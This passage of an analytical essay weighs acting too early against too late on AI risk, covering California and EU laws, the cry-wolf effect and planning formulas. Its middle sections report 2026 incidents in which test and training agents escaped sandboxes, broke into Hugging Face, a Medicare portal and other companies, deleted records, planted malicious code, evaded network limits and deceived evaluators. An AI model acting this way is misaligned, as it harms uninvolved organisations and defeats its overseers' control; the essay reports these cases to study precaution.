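| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
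| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 |

Opponents predicted that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California, discourage start-ups and make developers afraid to publish open-weight models. The bill never became law, so these predictions remain untested. They can't be tested on SB 53 either, because it leaves out the duties that worried opponents most. SB 53 probably costs large developers little, since several of them were already publishing safety plans before it passed.

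Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not object that the bill came too early, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. His criticism of how the bill chose which models to cover was fair, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A bad threshold does less damage in SB 53 because it determines who must publish a plan, rather than whom the state can sue for failing to prevent a disaster.

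### What the early laws produced

Supporters of early legislation can reply that governments learn to regulate AI by trying. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked experts including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to advise on a better approach. Their 2025 report recommended greater openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three. The failed bill helped produce a more workable law at almost no cost to the companies it would have covered.

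The AI Act has also produced expertise. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) summarises six reports on regulating general-purpose models, which the Commission's research centre published in October 2025 and which cover subjects including training thresholds and safety tests. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for the general-purpose rules, but it has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with those rules. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses experience from other safety-critical industries to advise companies on who should be responsible for serious risks.

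Unlike the high-risk duties, the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he wanted had been EU law for a year.

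This reply supports starting work early more than setting early deadlines. The Commission requested the high-risk standards more than a year before the AI Act became law, so a proposal was enough to begin the work. The binding deadlines that followed did not get the standards finished on time. Companies might have taken the standards less seriously if no law had been coming, but that is a reason to announce duties early, not to make them apply before the standards exist.

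Governments can also build expertise without a law, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. But such an institute can't require testing when a developer refuses. The EU now has that power, though *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) found that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before it took effect.

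## What false alarms do to later warnings

Companies that hurried to prepare for Colorado's AI Act, which the state then repealed, have a reason to prepare more slowly for the next law. Similarly, if a precaution against danger looks needless, some people may be less willing to act on the next warning. If that warning is true and they ignore it, the earlier false alarm will have caused part of the resulting harm.

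False alarms can make people less likely to listen to later warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The asymmetric-risk argument usually omits this effect and includes only the money and effort spent on the precaution itself.

### Adding lost credibility to the formula

In the plain formula, a precaution that costs *C* and removes a share *e* of an expected harm *pH* is worth taking if *p* is above *C* / (*eH*). Let *L* be the extra damage people can expect from later dangers if this alarm proves false. The alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so people come out ahead only if *C* + (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *epH*. This rearranges to:

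*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*eH* + *L*)

The precaution in the earlier example cost $1 billion, halved the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe and broke even at a 0.2% probability. Suppose a second catastrophe of the same size has a 10% chance of happening later, and that after a false alarm people respond less fully to the second warning, so their precautions remove 45% of the expected loss instead of 50%. The false alarm then adds expected damage of 10% × 5% × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, and the break-even probability rises to 6 ÷ 505, or about 1.2%. If the first catastrophe has a 1% probability, the precaution is worth taking under the original formula but not when this later damage is included.

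Raising the stakes hardly changes the threshold, as with precautions that could themselves cause a catastrophe. If both catastrophes were a hundred times larger, the threshold would still be about 1%.

*L* is close to zero for a precaution that few people notice, such as a small research programme, and largest for a public alarm. Even a precaution that works can damage credibility, because preventing the harm makes the precaution look needless, an effect called the preparedness paradox. But saying nothing can damage credibility too. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked people's trust in the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, to both its missed tornadoes and its false alarms.

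### Evidence from tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for the effect because most of them are false. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report that no tornado touched down in the warned area after 74% of American warnings over a five-year period. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts the direct cost of warnings at 234 million person-hours a year between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. It is much harder to estimate how many people die because earlier false alarms have made them slower to take shelter.

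In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, which is a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

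They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as strongly as the amount of notice people got. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less readily to avoid them. If that holds for other dangers, erring on the early side is not necessarily safer.

But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the idea that false alarms weaken responses to later warnings. Yet these people did not think false alarms were more common than people in other counties did. False alarms seem unlikely to reduce the trust of people who don't notice them, so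 something else about those counties may explain part of the difference.

Other research finds no effect. Trainor and colleagues cite several earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not make people less responsive. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

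Psychologists at the University of Washington found in a laboratory experiment that false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings, according to PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk. A laboratory experiment can rule out differences between counties as the cause, so the effect is probably real. Its size outside the laboratory is uncertain, and the 12 to 29% estimate is at the high end of the evidence.

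The effect may be weaker still for AI. A tornado warning expires within hours, and people can see that no tornado came. Most warnings about AI never reach a point when everyone agrees they were false.

### Marcus's charge against the AI companies

Gary Marcus thinks the industry has been raising false alarms for years. When Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in June 2026, he traced the habit back to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later went to Anthropic. Marcus accuses them of repeating one routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after its warnings about Mythos.

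AI companies do have a motive to describe AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that this description suggests only a few companies can build AI safely. Such talk helps them raise money, though it also frightens customers.

The charge is much weaker as an account of the danger. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are only two cases, and the second warning came with software flaws that outsiders could check. Anthropic had warned about attacks on software and had kept the model away from most attackers until filters were in place, so Marcus's point that the world has not ended does little to show that the warning was false.

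His accusation could matter even if he is wrong about the danger, because people who suspect a company of advertising will discount its warnings, including the true ones. The company keeps the publicity but shares the loss of trust with everyone else who warns about AI, so companies have too little reason to be careful.

### Whether people have stopped listening

Americans have become more concerned about AI, which suggests that repeated alarms have not made them numb to its risks. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 21% thought people were making AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, while 36% thought the opposite.

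Polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

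Officials also kept listening to warnings. Two months after the alarm over Mythos Preview, Amazon gave a warning, and within a day the government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline.

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people therefore share the companies' stated fears but distrust their leaders. This distrust can have many causes, such as worries about jobs, and the poll doesn't connect it to earlier warnings.

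Belief also differs from response, which *L* measures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, The Argument (2026) found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. The magazine's pollster, Lakshya Jain, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, which would explain the gap without any earlier false alarm.

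The closest thing to an experiment comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. In July and August 2026, it played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story, new to most participants, of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the effect as sizable, and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

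The focus groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story may not explain the whole result. The result still fits the polls. A warning from an AI executive persuades some people, but a real incident persuades more.

False alarms about AI may still have done harm. Concern may have grown because of events like the Hugging Face attack, and might have grown faster if people had trusted the companies more. But attention has shown no sign so far of collapsing as it does in the fable, and anyone who adds a large *L* to the cost of an AI precaution is relying on tornado research with conflicting findings.

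### The PHP flaws of October 2026

People have to agree on which alarms were false before they can measure the damage false alarms do. An emergency in October 2026 shows how hard agreeing can be.

PHP is a programming language that runs perhaps 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found flaws in it that looked worrying, but nobody could work out how to attack them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif developed a working attack with the help of AI models. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the researchers told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. Details leaked on October 20, and the foundation published the fixes the next day.

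Security agencies in several countries advised organisations that could not install the fixes immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems, and some people briefly lost access to parts of Wikipedia, according to the IT firm Alion (2026). The British government took down dozens of official websites (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Some Japanese banks also went offline.

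The expected wave of break-ins did not come. By October 26, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks on its decoy servers and sensors, but nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had each linked a successful attack to the flaws and then withdrawn the claim.

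A forecaster who applied the Weather Service's rule would call this a false alarm, because the event it warned of never happened. A security engineer would call it a true alarm, because the flaws were real and two companies had working attacks that they kept private. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that attackers started trying to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out. When Trainor and colleagues asked members of the public to define a false alarm, the answers also varied widely.

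The precautions explain only part of the calm. Many servers remained unpatched, yet criminals did not break into them in large numbers. Whittaker credits the secret preparation but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. An attack has to fit each server's setup, so one that works in a laboratory may fail almost everywhere else. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found that dozens of experts had made this point by October 23.

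Installing the patches was clearly right, since it took little effort and removed a real flaw. Going offline is harder to judge. On October 21 only a small circle knew how difficult the attack was, and losing a council website for a day does little harm. By October 23 there was much less reason to stay offline. The alarm may even have helped later defences, because frightened managers approve repairs they would otherwise postpone. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria hoped the publicity had had this effect. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

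The clearest false alarms were the reports that Sophos and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. Both companies publicly corrected them within days, which probably limited the damage.

### How to warn without losing credibility

A warning that gives a probability is harder to discredit than one that just predicts harm. If a forecaster gives twenty dangers a 10% chance each and two of them happen, the forecasts were accurate even though eighteen of the dangers never occurred. The Washington experiment, by LeClerc and Joslyn, found that weather warnings work best when they include a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. A probability also lets people decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Given a 5% chance of attack, a hobbyist might take a website down for the night while a hospital keeps its booking system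 running.

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would survive to check the forecast. People who warn of it can still build a track record on smaller predictions, such as when an open-weight model will match a given closed one.

Naming a single year is risky because even experts predict dates poorly, as Clark found when he reviewed the GPT-2 warnings. Someone who predicts a disaster in 2028 will look foolish in 2029 if it hasn't happened, even if the danger is as great as ever. But if a warning has no date, nothing can count against it. Giving probabilities for several dates avoids both problems, for example a 10% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2045.

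People who give a warning can say in advance what would show it was wrong. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it predicted that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If none appeared by April 2027, outsiders could fairly conclude that the company had exaggerated the urgency. Such conditions have to be prominent enough for critics to remember. Marcus treated the June release as proof of hype, although in April Anthropic had named its condition for release.

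When a warning proves false, an explanation may preserve some trust. The Warning Research Centre at University College London (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms because this can reduce scepticism. When Trainor and colleagues wrote in 2015, the Weather Service had no routine way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

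## What precautions that came too late cost

A forecaster who warns less often will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. OpenAI and Anthropic had several comparable misses in 2026, when models they were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers because a safeguard was missing or too weak. With these cases, we can compare acting too late with acting too early, at least for the kinds of harm that have happened so far.

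### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face struggled to analyse in July came from a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off its safety classifiers for the test to see the models' full ability, and relied on isolation instead. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that OpenAI described as "highly isolated", and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get onto the internet.

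Many agents took part, most of them running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset.

The damage could have been worse, because an altered public model could have harmed everyone who installed it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and its own software packages were clean. The agents did change one private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's working systems. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. The agents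 also entered four accounts on other services, using credentials that people had left exposed online.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Neither company appears to have published what the incident cost.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On May 26, agents in training got onto the internet through the same package server, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents continued until the server failed on July 4. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its security tests on July 7. A day later, agents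 were on the internet again and soon found another flaw that let them go much further.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how the agents were passing messages to one another, but by July 5 the staff had strong evidence that agents had taken over a server that the isolation depended on. Keeping the test off and cutting the sandbox's outside connections then would have delayed some research. OpenAI did both on July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

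It acted then because it had only just learned of the attack, after an alert on July 19 led its staff to the evidence. By then, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and somebody had told the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within a day it had found three intrusions, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found a fourth, from January.

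All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the other three, on a first assessment |
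| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious program in a public software library for about an hour | Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and attacked one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

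These four exclude an incident in a British government test, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it separately.

In July Anthropic considered the intrusions closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran the session from earlier points. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

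A developer can't rely on a model to notice that somebody forgot to disconnect it from the internet. The missing checks would have taken little effort. Anthropic lists testing every route to the internet before an exercise, watching the logs live, and telling the model which systems it may attack. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four intrusions.

Developers run these exercises as a precaution, to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. The exercises illustrate Sunstein's point that a precaution can create its own risks. The failure also interrupted safety work, because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found signs of trouble.

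### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent read some non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything.

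OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The flaw therefore stayed open for almost three months, and OpenAI knew about it for the last four weeks. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. The government also set up a taskforce, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The known damage to data was slight, so most of the harm has been officials' lost time and damage to OpenAI's standing with a government that is about to regulate it.

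### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also lost research time because of its missing safeguards. In July it accepted stricter controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity", and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

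A broader pause followed on August 18, when OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety at the same time.

On September 20 an agent in training got past its network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, far faster than in July, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to end the run, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), by the Chinese journalist 吴. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

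OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agencies found no sign of damage or of access to non-public information. On September 28 the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

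ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products kept running throughout the September pause. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own incidents. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, though nobody appears to have published a figure.

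By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed that developers document their safeguards before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

Only part of this expense comes from being late. OpenAI would have had to pay for offline training and a working stop button whenever it built them, but the delay added the costs of the break-ins, the investigations, the interruptions and the abandoned run. Waiting did help OpenAI's engineers choose what to build, because they knew which defences had failed. A year earlier they would have had to guess, and might have spent the money on the wrong ones.

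Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million whether a company builds it before or after an incident, and the incident it would prevent costs another $40 million. Building it early costs $10 million. Waiting costs $50 million if the incident happens and nothing if it doesn't, so building early is cheaper on average when the chance of an incident is above 20%. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability was 0.2%. Losses like those of 2026 can therefore justify cheap precautions against likely failures, such as checking that a test network is disconnected. To justify expensive precautions against unlikely failures, the possible loss has to be far larger.

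### Weighing late against early

None of these intrusions is known to have injured anyone, and the companies and agencies involved repaired most of the damage they found. One measure of severity is the reporting rule in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The rule would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would also exempt events during structured testing. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but the rule would probably not have covered it.

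The early precautions of 2026 probably disrupted more people than the late ones did. The government's order against Fable 5 took the model away from every customer for 19 days, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and didn't affect its products. Anthropic's first biology filter turned away students and patients for two months. The harm from late safeguards was of a different kind, because Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into companies that had not agreed to be part of any test. Nobody has totaled the harm on either side, and the visible harm alone doesn't show that acting late was the worse mistake.

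The list of intrusions may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but other developers may not have searched as thoroughly.

### Losses that have not happened

The asymmetric-risk argument is that acting too late may mean losing everything. Its force depends on a loss that nobody has observed, and none of these cases comes close to that, so anyone who cites the Hugging Face attack as proof of the argument is claiming too much.

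The absence of such a loss so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four intrusions and the Medicare breach are treated as six independent incidents, and each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there was a 94% chance that none would. With a 0.1% chance each, that rises to 99.4%, so the six incidents fit both estimates almost equally well. They are evidence against an estimate of 40%, which would have given less than a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all six. Ruling out 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 incidents without a catastrophe, and by then the models would be different.

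To cause a catastrophe, a model would first have to get out of its developer's control and then do enormous damage. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence about the first step. Isolation failed at two leading developers, and some failures went unnoticed for months, which should raise most people's estimate of the chance that a more capable model could escape. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the second step, because these models were looking for test answers or spending data, which they could get without damaging anything.

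Optimists can fairly find this reassuring. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. 吴 reports that OpenAI's agents deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating, though this too was in pursuit of a test score. Pessimists can reply that the damage stayed small because of what the agents happened to be seeking, and that the safeguards did little to limit it. An agent with administrator access and a more destructive task could have done far more harm at Hugging Face.

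Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to fail early, while the stakes are low. The systems in these cases did, and their developers have since added safeguards. But a developer can learn from a small failure only after noticing it. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August.

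## When to start preparing

The break-even probability helps people decide whether a precaution is worth taking, but not when to have it ready. For example, agents in training at OpenAI got onto the internet on May 26, 2026. The company took the right precaution by cutting its test environment's outside connections, but did so eight weeks late, on July 20.

If people knew when a danger would arrive, they could finish preparing the day before. Without a date, they may start too early and bear the burden of a precaution for years before they need it, or start too late and face the danger without one. The best plan balances these two risks.

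### Years too early and years too late

Let *T* be the unknown date the danger arrives and *r* the date people are ready for it. *F*(*r*) is the probability that the danger has arrived by *r*, so it rises as *r* gets later. Each year of being ready too early costs *c*, which includes upkeep and the value of whatever the precaution stops people from doing. Each year of facing the danger unprepared costs *k*.

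Suppose people consider getting ready one day later. If the danger has not arrived by then, which has probability 1 − *F*(*r*), they save a day's share of *c*. If it has arrived, they suffer a day's share of *k*. Postponing is worthwhile on average while *c*(1 − *F*(*r*)) is greater than *kF*(*r*). The expected saving shrinks and the expected loss grows as *r* gets later, so people should stop postponing when the two are equal:

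*c*(1 − *F*(*r*)) = *kF*(*r*)

Adding *cF*(*r*) to both sides gives *c* = (*c* + *k*)*F*(*r*), and therefore:

*F*(*r*) = *c* / (*c* + *k*)

Shops use the same formula to decide how much perishable stock to order. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, the right-hand side is 1/10. People should then be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the danger has already arrived.

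Turning that into a calendar year requires a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord gives one in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, for the arrival of transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126.

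Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The two definitions differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Cost of a late year | Be ready when the chance of arrival reaches | On Ord's forecast | On Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times an early year | 10% | About 2029 | 2027 |
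| The same as an early year | 50% | 2038 | 2030 |
| One-ninth of an early year | 90% | About 2126 | After 2050 |

The medians are eight years apart, but the 10% dates are only about two years apart. People who think starting late is far worse than starting early can agree on when to start preparing without agreeing on the median. The disagreement matters much more for expensive precautions.

Under the formula, the best date to be ready moves later as the yearly cost of being early, *c*, rises, even if the danger stays the same. Suppose each late year costs $9 billion and a safety programme costs $1 billion a year. On Ord's forecast, the programme should be ready in about 2029. If it also blocks useful work worth $1.25 billion a year, *c* rises to $2.25 billion and the target probability to 20%, which Ord's forecast reaches in 2031. If *c* rises to $9 billion, the date moves to 2038.

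Planning to be ready in 2029 would be right if each year of being late does nine times as much harm as each year of being early, even though the plan will probably look foolish in hindsight. On Ord's figures, it has a 90% chance of being early and a 50% chance of being early by nine years or more.

Dangers arrive at different times, and Ord's forecast covers only one kind. AI agents that break into other companies' computers arrived in 2026, so for precautions against them *F* is already 1 and the best date has passed. Other dangers may never arrive. If a danger has a 30% chance of ever arriving, *F* never rises above 30%, and under the formula getting ready is worthwhile only if a year too late is at least 2.3 times as bad as a year too early. Someone who doubts the danger but accepts the formula can therefore reasonably reject a burdensome precaution permanently and still support a less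 burdensome one.

### When the loss comes all at once

The formula assumes that people who are late can catch up and incur *k* only until they do. But some harms happen only once, and preparing afterwards is useless. Let *D* be the loss people would suffer from being unprepared when such a harm happens.

Suppose the danger has not arrived yet and people consider waiting another year. They save *c*. But the danger may arrive during that year, and then they lose *D*. The chance that it arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived already, is the hazard rate *h*. Waiting therefore costs *hD* on average, and people should go on waiting only while *c* is greater than *hD*. They should be ready when the hazard rate rises to:

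*h*(*r*) = *c* / *D*

The first derivation gives the same result. Getting ready slightly later saves *c* with probability 1 − *F*(*r*) and loses *D* with a probability that depends on *f*(*r*), the rate at which *F* rises. Setting *c*(1 − *F*(*r*)) equal to *Df*(*r*) gives *f*(*r*) / (1 − *F*(*r*)) = *c* / *D*, where the left-hand side is the hazard rate.

Ord doesn't publish hazard rates, but the probabilities he gives imply average rates. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5.

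| Period | Chance of arrival by the end of it | Average chance in each year, if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 50% | 6.5% |
| 2038 to 2126 | 90% | 1.8% |

In the earlier worked example, a precaution halved the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Suppose transformative AI would cause such a catastrophe on arrival, so that *D* is $500 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year then has a threshold of 0.2%. The hazard rate is already above that, so the precaution should be in place now. At $25 billion a year, the threshold is 5%, which the hazard rate passes in about 2029. At $50 billion a year, the threshold is 10%, which the hazard rate never reaches on these averages, so people should not take the precaution.

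These dates depend on how likely the catastrophe is once the technology exists. If transformative AI has only a 10% chance of causing it, *D* is $50 billion and every threshold is ten times higher. The $1 billion precaution still passes, at its new threshold of 2%, but the $25 billion one never does.

The hazard rate in the table falls after 2038. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, it is probably harder to build than forecasters thought and may be a long way off. When *D* is $500 billion, the $25 billion precaution prevents an expected loss of about $32 billion a year between 2031 and 2038, but only about $9 billion a year after that. People should therefore drop it around 2038, unless newer evidence has changed the forecast. If they could not drop it, the later losses would outweigh the earlier gains within a decade. A precaution that is hard to lift, such as a law, therefore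 needs a stronger case than an equally expensive one that a company can switch off.

### Working back from the date

Both rules give the date when people should be ready. To find when to start, they have to subtract the lead time, which is long for some preparations.

The European standards bodies took three years and five months to publish the first of the standards that the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on, and the rest are still unfinished. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". In Ord's forecast, transformative AI has a 3.5% chance per year of arriving before 2029, or about 5% over any 18 months in that period.

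Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and the time for people to act on it. A new field of research takes longer. Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years before writing the essay, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

| Preparation | Lead time | Start to be ready by 2029 | Start to be ready by 2038 |
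|---|---|---|---|
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 2027 | 2036 |
| The first EU standard for high-risk AI | 3 years and 5 months | 2025 | 2034 |
| A book | About 5 years | 2024 | 2033 |
| A field of research | About 10 years | 2019 | 2028 |

Anyone who accepts the 2029 date is already too late to begin most of these on time. That is a reason to start at once rather than give up, because under the first rule the expected loss keeps rising the longer people wait past the best date. Ord applies similar reasoning to his own work. A book begun now has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, but it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

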